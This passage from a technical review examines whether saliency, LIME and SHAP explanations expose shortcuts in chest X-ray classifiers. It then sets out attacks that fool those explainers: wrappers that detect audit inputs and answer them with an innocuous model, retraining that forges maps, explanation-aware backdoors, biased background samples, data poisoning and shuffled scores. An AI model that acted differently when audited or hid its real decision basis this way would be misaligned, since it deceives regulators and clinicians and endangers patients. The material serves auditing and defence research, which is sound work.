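*When Explanations Lie*, a teaching exercise from the MICCAI Educational Challenge, shows how much the result can depend on the explanation method. It uses 64×64-pixel chest X-rays of children, with a bright square added to the top left corner of every pneumonia film and the bottom right corner of every normal film. A network trained on these films classified all the marked test films correctly, but only 67.1% of the same films without markers. An ordinary network scored 87.5%, and always answering "pneumonia" would have scored about 62.5%.

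Covering both corners of one marked pneumonia X-ray with grey reduced the predicted probability of pneumonia from almost 1 to 0.40. The exercise then measured the share of each map's attribution that fell inside the marker.

| Method | Share of credit in the marker |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 |
| Plain gradient | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 |

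The marker covers 1.6% of the film, and Grad-CAM placed about that share of its attribution there, as a random map would. Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, so small objects in a corner can disappear. Occlusion had an advantage because its sliding mask was exactly the size of the marker. These figures come from a single film, and the methods might rank differently on others.

The exercise doesn't include LIME or SHAP. At its default settings, LIME could miss this shortcut completely, because it hides a region by filling it with the region's average colour, which leaves a uniformly bright square unchanged. The importance SHAP assigned to the marker would depend on whether the background films also contained it.

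### Maps for networks with and without the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a much larger test with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, the hand X-rays were for estimating the age of a child's bones, and they added the tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

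To check whether a network relied on the pattern, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as having learned the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the pattern. They counted a comparison network as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every pattern.

Adebayo and colleagues then used SSIM to measure how similar the maps of tagged films were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

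| Films and method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Hand, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hand, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Knee, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |

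The maps matched the ideal quite well when the network used the tag (first column), but almost as well when it ignored the tag (second column). With SmoothGrad on the knee films, the two scores were nearly identical. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the score was higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). A highlighted tag on a gradient-based map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone also tests the network by editing the image.

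SSIM probably exaggerates the false alarms somewhat, because it gives a high score to any map that shares large blank areas with the ideal map. Both columns have this weakness, so comparing them is fairer than relying on the absolute numbers. None of the four methods reliably exposed the blurred background, which has no sharp shape for a map to outline.

All four methods are gradient-based, so their scores don't apply to LIME or to the versions of SHAP that hide regions. LIME and these versions of SHAP can make other errors, but they don't highlight a sharp edge just because it is there. If hiding the tag doesn't change the model's output, they assign the tag no importance.

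### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The tests above depend on someone knowing where to look. A developer who doesn't know that the tag matters may inspect only films without one, where the map can't highlight it. The developer could then detect the shortcut only if it distorted the map in some other way.

Adebayo and colleagues found that learning the shortcut somewhat changed a network's maps of untagged hand films. For three of the four methods, the similarity to a normal network's maps was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their scale. But a developer usually has only one network, and its maps may look ordinary when there are none from a version that never learned the shortcut to compare them with.

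*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion using information theory. It measures how much an explanation reveals about whether the network depends on a planted pattern. The explanations often contained a lot of this information, but in forms that people usually couldn't see. A program that compares thousands of maps might therefore find shortcuts that a person looking at a few would miss.

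Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on user-defined concepts. A control group saw only predictions.

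When participants had no warning about possible shortcuts, the control group gave a classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4, and the groups with explanations gave it 3. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the SmoothGrad group's median was still 3, and only the TCAV group's fell to 2. The study used images of dogs, so radiologists looking at chest films might do better or worse.

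Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, also planted shortcuts, but in chest X-rays, and reported better results for some methods, so Adebayo and colleagues' findings may not apply to every technique. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a visible shortcut, showing that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

The shoulders in DeGrave and colleagues' films are probably the best medical example of a map highlighting a specific feature that nobody had named beforehand. But the researchers already suspected that the two sources differed, and they had to compare many films to work out what the highlights meant. In Zech and colleagues' study, a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department films from those of its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, but the researchers learned why only by going through the images themselves.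 The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

### When the map stays inside the lungs

A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when its map highlights only the lungs. In Zech and colleagues' grid, 36 of the 49 squares indicated which hospital the film came from, so many of them must have lain over the chest. Each square also responds to some of the film around it, so this doesn't prove that the clue was in the lung tissue itself. If one hospital's scanner makes lungs look slightly grainier, a pneumonia classifier can use the grain, and a faithful map will highlight the lungs.

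The resolution of the map also affects whether attributions outside the anatomy are visible. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. A coarse map can spread the attribution for a wire over the lung beneath it, so that the network appears to be using the lung.

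Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, measured how well maps match the lungs as a whole. They used variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among each layer's inputs. They counted pixels above half of the map's maximum as highlighted, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) between the highlighted area and a hand-drawn outline of both lungs. The best average IoU was 0.77. A variant that ignores the network's learned weights reached only 0.11 to 0.14, so the procedure alone doesn't produce high scores.

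IoU measures how closely the highlighted area matches the whole of both lungs, so an IoU of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the credit fell inside them. If the highlighted area covered both lungs completely, 23% of it would lie outside them. A map that highlighted only a single opacity filling a tenth of the lungs would have all of its credit inside them but an IoU of 0.10. The share of credit inside the lungs is the credit within their outline divided by the total. The teaching exercise made this calculation for its marker.

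The films that reached 0.77 came from COVID-19 patients whose X-rays showed no signs of pneumonia, and the study describes only three such films. For ordinary pneumonia, which was visible on the films, the best average was 0.57. Hathalia and colleagues warn that overlap with the lungs doesn't show that a map has found the disease. They note that a diffuse pattern will cover more of the lungs than a small opacity. But a classifier that responds to the general look of the lungs, including any effects of the scanner, would also be expected to produce high scores on films without visible pneumonia. The networks weren't tested at another hospital, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

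## Classifiers that behave differently when LIME or SHAP tests them

The classifiers in the previous section learned their shortcuts by accident, and nobody had tried to hide those shortcuts. A supplier who wanted to hide one could write a program that recognises the unrealistic masked images that LIME and SHAP use, and scores them by a different rule from the one it applies to real images.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this idea into an attack. They imagine a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Customers and regulators can see the classifier's outputs for any input they send but can't see how it works, and they may run LIME or SHAP before approving it. The company wraps the classifier in extra code, which Slack and colleagues call scaffolding, so that its decisions stay biased while its explanations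 look harmless. Hiding a model's reliance on an unacceptable feature in this way is known as fairwashing.

### The wrapper

The company needs three programs: the biased classifier $f$, an innocuous model $\psi$, and a detector that tells real inputs from the explainer's test inputs. The customer receives the combination

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the real-world data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

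The detector decides which case applies. Training it takes four steps.

1. Collect a sample of real inputs.
2. Alter each one in the way LIME or SHAP would.
3. Label the originals "real" and the altered copies "test", except for any copies that happen to match an original.
4. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart.

For step 4, Slack and colleagues used a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees (100 in their case). *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) describes the detector as a critic that rates how realistic an input is, and $f$ handles everything rated 0.5 or higher. A supplier could change that cut-off. Lowering it would send more real patients to $f$, but also more test inputs, which could expose the bias.

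Because the attack doesn't change $f$, Noppel (2026) classes it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* as manipulation of the system around a model rather than of the model itself.

### The three-region film under attack

The original classifier's score for the chest film from the earlier sections depends mostly on the corner marker $M$ and only slightly on the lung opacity $L$. To see how the wrapper changes the explanation, suppose the supplier's detector recognises every masked image and the innocuous model scores those images on the opacity alone, giving 0.90 if it is visible and 0.10 if it isn't.

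| L | M | B | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 (real film) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The wrapper changes the marker's SHAP value from 0.60 to 0 and the opacity's from 0.20 to 0.80. With the wrapper, LIME gives the same coefficients at any kernel width, because the wrapped scores follow the formula $0.10+0.80L$ exactly. The linear fit also improves, from 98% of the variation to 100%, so the quality check that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend would make the manipulated explanation look more reliable than the unmanipulated one.

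The classifier still relies on the marker for real patients. A real film with an opacity and no marker goes to the original classifier and scores 0.20, so a hospital that doesn't use markers would miss the pneumonia.

The attack works neatly here because the two models' outputs match on the full film, but they would differ for a patient whose film shows a marker and no opacity. For that patient, the original classifier scores the complete film at 0.60, while every masked version scores 0.10. SHAP's credits must add up to the 0.50 difference. The score rises only when the last region is restored, and each of the three regions comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 0.17. An accurate map would give the marker the full 0.50.

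SHAP's sum rule therefore leaves a trace of the attack, but the trace would be faint on a realistic map. With 50 regions, each would get 0.01, which would appear as a pale tint over the whole film that a reader could easily take for noise. LIME has no sum rule, and its map of this film, also with 50 regions, would be practically blank. Its formula would predict a score of about 0.10, while the classifier scores the film at 0.60. Comparing the two scores would reveal that something was wrong, but the coloured overlay doesn't show them.

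### Experiments on defendants, communities and borrowers

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three tabular datasets, using 90% of each for training and 10% for testing. COMPAS contains the criminal histories and demographic details of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and labels each as at high or low risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, labelled by whether violent crime is above the median. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, labelled as good or bad customers.

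The biased classifiers used only race for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, and only gender for German Credit. For the first two datasets, the innocuous model used a decoy, an invented yes/no column uncorrelated with race. A second version used two such columns and predicted 1 if exactly one of them was 1. For German Credit, the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

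To imitate LIME, the researchers added random noise to every value in a row, so a yes/no column might contain a value such as 0.37, which no real person has. To imitate SHAP, they replaced randomly chosen values with those from ten background cases, each the centre of a cluster of similar rows. When they compressed the COMPAS rows and their LIME-style copies to two dimensions, the two groups were clearly distributed differently. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) had already found a statistically significant difference between LIME's altered inputs and the training data.

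The first three columns of results below give the share of test cases in which the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanation. The last two give the share in which the wrapped classifier made the same prediction as the original.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same prediction, LIME attack | Same prediction, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
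| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 100% | 80% |

The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME and changed no predictions on the test cases. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy column's went from 0 to 0.42. When the attack used two decoys, LIME ranked them as the top two columns for nearly everyone, and race came third about as often as any other column.

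The attack fooled SHAP less often than the paper's introduction suggests. With two decoys, SHAP still ranked race first for a third of the COMPAS defendants and for 29% of the communities. According to the introduction, neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker results with two decoys to SHAP's sum rule, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one is most informative. In an invented example with ten features, a person's real score is 1, the innocuous model would give 0, and the average score for the background cases is 0.5. Even if the detector is perfect, SHAP has to distribute the mismatch between 1 and 0 equally, which adds 0.10 to every feature. A single decoy ends up with −0.40 and race with 0.10. Two decoys share their credit and get −0.15 each, which is not much larger in size than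 race's 0.10. A few test inputs that the detector misses could then be enough to make race the top-ranked feature.

The last column of the table shows another weakness. The wrapped classifier's predictions can differ from the original's when the detector misclassifies a real case as a test input and passes it to the innocuous model. If the decoy column is 1 for half of the communities, the innocuous model's prediction matches the biased model's half the time by chance. The 75% match on Communities and Crime then means that the innocuous model handled about half of the real communities. The decoy did determine the prediction for those communities, so an explanation that ranked it first was correct. The 100% success rate on this dataset therefore probably includes many cases with no bias to hide. By the same reasoning, the innocuous model handled about 18% of the COMPAS defendants.

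Noppel says this kind of attack can easily achieve perfect agreement with the original model. That fits the LIME results but not the SHAP ones. Scaffolded classifiers built to hide their bias from SHAP gave different predictions from the original model in 9% to 25% of real cases.

### How accurate the detector must be

Slack and colleagues also built detectors of varying quality for COMPAS and measured each by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged rows that were test inputs with the share of test inputs that it flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. With a poor detector, both LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race first. LIME kept doing so until the detector was fairly accurate, but was very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP's rankings began to change at a score of about 0.45, but more gradually, and hiding race from SHAP completely required a very accurate detector.

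A detector trained for one explainer doesn't necessarily work against the other. Classifiers wrapped to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those wrapped to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. This makes sense because LIME adds noise to every column, while SHAP leaves some values unchanged and replaces others. A detector that looks for noise may therefore find nothing unusual in a SHAP row. An auditor who ran both methods would have caught the LIME attack, but a supplier who expected both tests could train the detector on both kinds of input.

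Changing the explainer's settings offered little protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well at kernel widths from a fifth of the default to about a quarter above it, and with a different distance measure. The attack on SHAP worked equally well when the auditor used 5 or 15 background cases instead of the 10 used to train the detector. It was even more effective with a background of all zeros, which is equivalent to a black fill in an image.

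*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) found SHAP easier to defend than LIME and attributed this to SHAP's more realistic test inputs. It also noted that its defence doesn't cover an attacker who uses the wrapper only some of the time. For instance, a supplier might switch the wrapper on only for films with a marker.

### From tables to scans

None of these experiments involved images. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists the scaffolding attack as tested only on tabular data. *SHLIME* (2025) rebuilds the attack and again illustrates it with COMPAS. *Deceiving Post-Hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection* applies it to computer network security. Three arXiv searches found no version that works on images, although a medical journal may have published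 one. How well the attack would work on medical scans can therefore only be inferred.

The detector would probably be easier to build for scans than for tables, at least against LIME. LIME's default settings fill about half of the image with patches, each a single colour. Real X-rays have some noise almost everywhere except in fully black or white areas, so a short program that counts identical neighbouring pixels might be enough. It would make some mistakes, such as on real X-rays where a hospital has covered the patient's name with a grey box. A trained network could learn to ignore these boxes. Zech and colleagues' network could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly from differences much less obvious than grey patches.

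*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* made 500 masked copies of each of 200 photographs and recorded the class that an ordinary network ranked first for each copy. The answers were concentrated in a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", which is understandable given the grey patches. The network's output often revealed that an image was masked, even though nobody had trained it to detect masking. This suggests that a classifier that wasn't built to deceive can still behave a little like a scaffolded one, with one pattern of responses for real images and another for masked ones.

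Masked images aren't always easy to spot. *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that filling a region with its own average colour can change the image almost invisibly. Such images would be harder to detect, but missing them also matters less to the attacker, since a change that small may barely affect the original classifier's score.

SHAP could be harder to fool than LIME on scans, as it is on tables. KernelSHAP often hides just one region, and if the fill comes from another patient's X-ray, the patch has a natural texture. However, the ribs would rarely line up at its edges, and a network could learn to detect the mismatch. On tables, the SHAP attack had the side effect of changing many predictions. It might change fewer on scans, where a misaligned patch is easier to recognise than an unusual combination of numbers, but nobody appears to have measured this.

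More realistic fills would only partly help an auditor avoid detection. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which would make the altered images harder for the detector to recognize. But if the auditor sends films to the supplier's server, a thousand variations of the same chest film arriving within a few minutes are suspicious, even if each one looks natural. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* advises auditors to limit how fast they send queries for this reason.

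### A decoy that a radiologist would accept

The innocuous model is probably the harder part of the attack to transfer to medical images. In two of the three tables, the researchers could add a meaningless column and use it as the decoy. A map that highlights a meaningless patch of film would not reassure a radiologist, so the innocuous model for a chest X-ray has to respond to something like a lung opacity, even on films with half their regions missing.

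Such a model would itself detect pneumonia to some extent, but a supplier might still use the shortcut for diagnosis because it can produce better test results, as it did in Zech and colleagues' experiment with unequal pneumonia rates. The supplier could advertise those results and use the weaker, innocuous model only to produce the maps. The innocuous model wouldn't have to be good at diagnosis, as long as it usually responded to the part of the lung that a radiologist would point to.

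The innocuous model would still have to agree with the original classifier reasonably often. Suppose a film has an opacity but no marker, and the original classifier scores it at 0.20. The wrapped classifier scores masked versions of the film at 0.90 whenever the opacity is visible, so with 50 regions SHAP gives the opacity 0.79 and each other region −0.01. A clinician who saw a strongly highlighted opacity next to a low pneumonia score might well ask why. A supplier could reduce such mismatches, and keep the map within the anatomy, by having the innocuous model look for signs of the hospital inside the lungs. This may be possible, because Zech and colleagues found such signs across most of the film.

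### Who could carry out the attack

The attacker needs real data to train the detector. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) describes this as a serious limitation, because training data are often confidential. Lack of data would stop an outsider, but it would be unlikely to stop the supplier of a medical classifier, who has the images used to train it.

Scaffolding also matters mainly when a hospital or regulator runs LIME or SHAP itself, on a classifier that it can query but not inspect. If the supplier's product generates the maps, the supplier doesn't need a detector, because the product can display explanations of a different model. Baniecki and Biecek describe research on a remote service that does this, in which users would have needed an impractically large number of queries to notice.

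Slack and colleagues tested only KernelSHAP and left gradient-based explanations to future research. An auditor with access to the network's internals could bypass the wrapper by applying Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP directly to the network. The auditor would probably also find the code that sends some images to a second model. To deceive that auditor, a supplier would have to build the deception into the network's weights, as Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger did to mislead LIME in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (2024).

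## Retrained models and chosen background data

A supplier can retrain the network so that a single set of weights produces both the usual decisions and the misleading maps, without a separate detector. The supplier can instead leave the network unchanged and manipulate the SHAP explanation by choosing the reference cases that SHAP compares the patient with.

### Same decision, different probabilities

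Hospitals often act on a yes/no decision, such as whether a film scores above 0.5. LIME fits its formula to the scores instead, and a score can move anywhere between 0.5 and 1 without changing the decision. Hegde and colleagues developed Makrut, an attack on LIME that exploits this.

The three-region film shows how the gap helps a supplier. Suppose that the hospital flags every film that scores above 0.5, and the supplier retrains the classifier to give these new scores:

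| Opacity | Marker | Original score | Retrained score | Do both versions flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.90 | 0.99 | yes |
| visible | hidden | 0.20 | 0.49 | no |
| hidden | visible | 0.60 | 0.51 | yes |
| hidden | hidden | 0.10 | 0.01 | no |

Both the original and the retrained classifier flag a film only if the marker is visible. For the original classifier, LIME with equal weights gave the marker 0.60 and the opacity 0.20. For the retrained classifier, LIME gives them 0.50 and 0.48 at any kernel width, because the new scores follow the formula $0.01+0.48L+0.50M$ exactly. SHAP also gives 0.50 and 0.48. A radiologist would see the two regions in nearly the same colour, although the opacity still has no effect on the decision.

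The supplier can't make the opacity rank first without changing the decision on at least one masked copy. The difference between the marker and opacity coefficients equals the difference between the scores of the marker-only and opacity-only copies, and those scores must stay on opposite sides of 0.5 if no decision is to change. The supplier could change a decision by, for instance, lowering the marker-only score to 0.30. Tests on real films wouldn't reveal the change, because real films don't have grey patches.

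An auditor could fit LIME to the decisions instead, counting a flagged copy as 1 and any other as 0. For the classifier in the table, the marker would then get a weight of 1 and the opacity a weight of 0. But if the marker-only copy scored 0.30, the marker and the opacity would each get 0.5.

Hegde and colleagues warn that LIME's explanations can be unfaithful even when the auditor can verify that the answers come from the model under audit. This check would catch a supplier who secretly answers the auditor's queries with a different model. It doesn't help against Makrut, because the same network produces the misleading answers and diagnoses patients.

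An attacker can use Makrut for three purposes. The first is to make LIME's explanations uninformative for the entire model. An auditor might blame LIME for this, since its maps are sometimes almost blank without any manipulation. The second purpose is fairwashing, which in a medical device could mean hiding the network's reliance on a hospital marker. The third is to plant a backdoor, so that LIME returns an explanation of the attacker's choice whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input.

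If a regulator's test films all had the same stamp, a supplier who knew this could use the stamp as the trigger and produce reassuring maps only during the audit. But LIME would mask a trigger confined to one region in about half of its copies of the film, so a faint pattern across the whole film might work better.

To use Makrut, an attacker needs control of the network's weights or its training data. Noppel, one of Makrut's developers, writes that the team attacked LIME, SHAP and RISE on both images and tables, and extended the attack from changing the weights to poisoning the training data. Applying Makrut to medical scans should therefore take less adaptation than applying the scaffolding attack, whose published tests used only tables.

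The retrained network also has to pass ordinary performance tests. Noppel distinguishes networks that match an unmanipulated one in accuracy from those that match its individual predictions, including its mistakes. Matching accuracy would probably be enough for a new product, since the hospital has no earlier version to compare it with. If the product is a software update, the hospital can compare the two versions film by film, so the supplier would want to match the old predictions.

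### Hiding one feature by retraining

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me* (2020), used a simpler form of retraining. They took a trained network and trained it further with an additional penalty on its sensitivity to the feature they wanted to hide:

$$L' = L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|.$$

Here $L$ is the original loss, $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ for person $i$, and $n$ is the number of people in the training data. The penalty makes the loss as flat as possible with respect to feature $j$, and $\alpha$, which they set to 3, controls the penalty's weight.

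They tried this on four tables of personal data, including COMPAS and German Credit, hiding features such as gender, race and age. Accuracy barely changed. In one dataset, gender became effectively the least important feature, even for people who weren't in the training data. The effect carried over to all six explanation methods they tested, including LIME and a version of SHAP based on Expected Gradients. With LIME and three other methods, gender dropped out of the top ranks for thousands of people.

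A low score for gender can be correct even if a network treats men and women differently, because the network may ignore gender and use other columns that reveal it. To check for this, Dimanov and colleagues trained comparison networks with the sensitive feature held constant. These were less accurate than the retrained networks, which suggests that the retrained networks still used the feature. This is possible because the penalty applies only at the values that occur in the data. If gender is recorded as 0 or 1, the network's output can be flat around both values and still change sharply between them.

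For a chest X-ray, the equivalent would be to penalize the network's sensitivity to the pixels in the corner containing the marker. This might hide the marker from a plain gradient map, but it should work less well against LIME or KernelSHAP. Both replace the whole marker at once, so they would measure how much the score changes without it, even if the gradient is nearly flat. Dimanov and colleagues did not test images, so this is a prediction.

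Honest developers sometimes do something very similar in explanation-guided learning, where they penalise a network when its map differs from the regions a person has marked as relevant, hoping that it will stop using shortcuts. Noppel warns that this may accidentally forge the explanation instead of correcting the network. If a team penalised credit outside the lungs, the maps could stay inside them while the network still recognised the hospital. Measuring the overlap with the lungs wouldn't reveal the problem, but testing the network at another hospital might.

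### Triggers and gradient-based maps

Researchers had been retraining image networks to manipulate gradient-based maps for several years before Makrut. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this with standard networks for everyday photographs, and Baniecki and Biecek list Grad-CAM among the methods that Heo and colleagues attacked. One version of the attack took credit away from the pixels that originally had the most, and another swapped the maps of two classes.

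Backdoors make this kind of manipulation more selective. An ordinary backdoor causes a wrong prediction when the trigger appears, but it also tends to give itself away, because the map highlights the trigger. Two defences, SentiNet and Februus, look for such highlights. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained networks to avoid them. The networks give normal predictions and maps until the trigger appears, and then do one of three things, depending on how the attacker trained them:

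- show a false map while the prediction stays correct;
- change the prediction and show a map that draws attention elsewhere;
- change the prediction but keep the map that the image would normally have.

The attack bypassed both defences, and one variant misled three explanation methods at once. In a hospital, an attacker who had controlled the model's training could later add a small mark to an X-ray to change the prediction from "pneumonia" to "normal", and the explanation map would look the same. The attacker would need access to both the training and the patient's image.

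A 2025 attack by Noppel and Wressnegger has two stages. The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor by poisoning the training data. Once the network is in use, the attacker makes small changes to each image to hide the trigger from the explanation map, and can choose a new map for every image.

Noppel's tables of published attacks include five works from 2025 and 2026, none of which targets a black-box method such as LIME. The tables omit the two SHAP attacks described next, which use biased sampling and shuffled scores, so newer work may be missing too.

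### A biased sample of reference cases

A supplier can also exploit SHAP's dependence on the background data. In a linear model, a feature with weight 2 and value 1 gets a credit of $2\times(1-0.2)=1.6$ if its average in the background data is 0.2, but only 0.4 if the average is 0.8. The supplier can therefore remove three-quarters of the credit by choosing different background data, without changing the model or the patient's data.

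An auditor might try to prevent this by checking that the background cases have typical scores. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) shows how the audited party can choose a sample that passes such a check. For example, suppose that a classifier's score is $2M+2L$, where $M$ is 1 if the film has a marker and $L$ is 1 if it has an opacity, and that every film in the archive has exactly one of the two. The patient's film has both and scores 4.

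| Background sample | Films with a marker | Films with an opacity | Average score | Marker's credit | Opacity's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 20% | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Biased | 80% | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Every background film scores 2, so comparing the two samples' scores shows no difference. SHAP's credits also add up to 2 in both cases, as they should. An auditor who counted the markers on the films would notice the difference immediately.

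The published algorithm selects background cases more carefully than this. It first calculates the credit the sensitive feature would get with each available case as the reference. SHAP averages these amounts over the background data, so the algorithm makes cases that produce a low credit more likely to be selected. It tries a range of selection probabilities, draws 100 samples with each, and runs a fraud check on every sample to measure how often the check would flag them. This lets the audited party reduce the credit as far as possible while keeping the risk of detection acceptably low. The check compares the model's scores for the sample with its scores for the full data, and doesn't examine the cases themselves.

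Small samples make the manipulation easier to hide. If 20% of the archive's films have a marker, a random sample of 20 films will contain seven or more with a marker about 9% of the time. A supplier could deliberately pick a sample with seven marked films, lowering the marker's credit from 1.6 to 1.3, and an auditor who counted the markers would have little reason for suspicion. In a random sample of 200 films, it would be practically impossible for 35% to have a marker.

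The attacker only needs to control which cases the auditor receives. In a device audit, the supplier might send the hospital a hundred films, described as representative, to use as SHAP's background data. This could affect Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP and any version of KernelSHAP that fills hidden regions from other patients' films. The attack doesn't work if the auditor fills hidden regions with black or a blur, because SHAP then uses no background sample that the supplier could bias.

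The experiments used tables rather than images, and the algorithm hides only one sensitive feature at a time. The one-feature limit could be a serious obstacle on X-rays, where Zech and colleagues found signs of the hospital across most of the image. A background sample chosen to reduce the credit given to the corner marker might leave the credit given to other regions almost unchanged. The attack also applies only to SHAP methods that use marginal replacement, although most methods in the SHAP software do.

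### Poisoned data

Data poisoning alters the cases, whereas biased sampling uses genuine ones. In separate work from 2022, Baniecki and Biecek used data poisoning against SHAP on tabular data. The attacker must be able to edit the reference data but doesn't need to change the model.

In the example above, the supplier could start with 100 representative films and paint a marker onto 60 of those that have only an opacity. The marker's credit would fall to 0.4, as it did with the biased sample. But the opacity's credit would stay at 0.4, and the average background score would rise from 2 to 3.2, so a check on the scores could reveal the change. An auditor with access to the hospital's archive could also compare the altered films with the originals. This attack would suit someone who can edit the stored reference set, such as a contractor who maintains it.

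Poisoning the training data is usually harder, because the attacker can influence the explanations only through what the network learns. Noppel describes one method that surrounds each target image with poisoned examples, and calls it resource-intensive and limited to a few images. In a 2024 master's thesis that Noppel supervised, Thassilo Helmoldt tried to plant an explanation-aware backdoor using poisoned data alone. His method adjusted every batch of training images in around 100 steps, so that ordinary training would push the network towards the attacker's goal. It worked in some settings, but failed when the network was trained on a different model of graphics card or with the batches in a different order. A hospital that contributes only some of the images to a shared training set couldn't use this method, since it would have to alter every image in the set and predict how the developer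 would train the network.

### Shuffled scores

*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* describes a way to fool SHAP without retraining the model or altering the data. The supplier lets the model score a group of cases, then swaps the scores between them to favour some people over others. For example, four patients might have urgency scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 whichever patient gets which score, so an explanation that depends only on such averages can't reveal the swap. The paper proves that Shapley values are vulnerable to this attack.

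Despite the paper's title, the standard SHAP software can detect the manipulation because it estimates the values differently. The experiments tested this software and linear SHAP, a version for linear models, on tables rather than images.

The attacker must control the step between the model's output and the score that the user sees. The same case can then get different scores depending on which other cases it arrives with, which would look suspicious in a diagnostic classifier. The paper says that the attack can still work in ranking systems, where this consistency matters less. The closest hospital equivalent is software that sorts X-rays by urgency. A supplier could move one clinic's patients up the list, and staff might not notice, because a patient's position always depends on who else is waiting. Auditing the software one film at a time wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because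 the attack needs at least two scores to swap.

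## Small changes to the image that move the explanation

An attacker who can edit a patient's image, but not the network or the background data, can add a faint pattern that changes the attribution map without changing the prediction. The main published tests used gradient-based maps and, in one case, Deep SHAP, but did not include LIME or KernelSHAP.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, write the attack as a search for an altered image $x'$ that solves

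$$\min_{x'}\ \phi\big(I(x'),I(x)\big)+\lambda L\big(x',f(x)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le x'_i\le 1.$$

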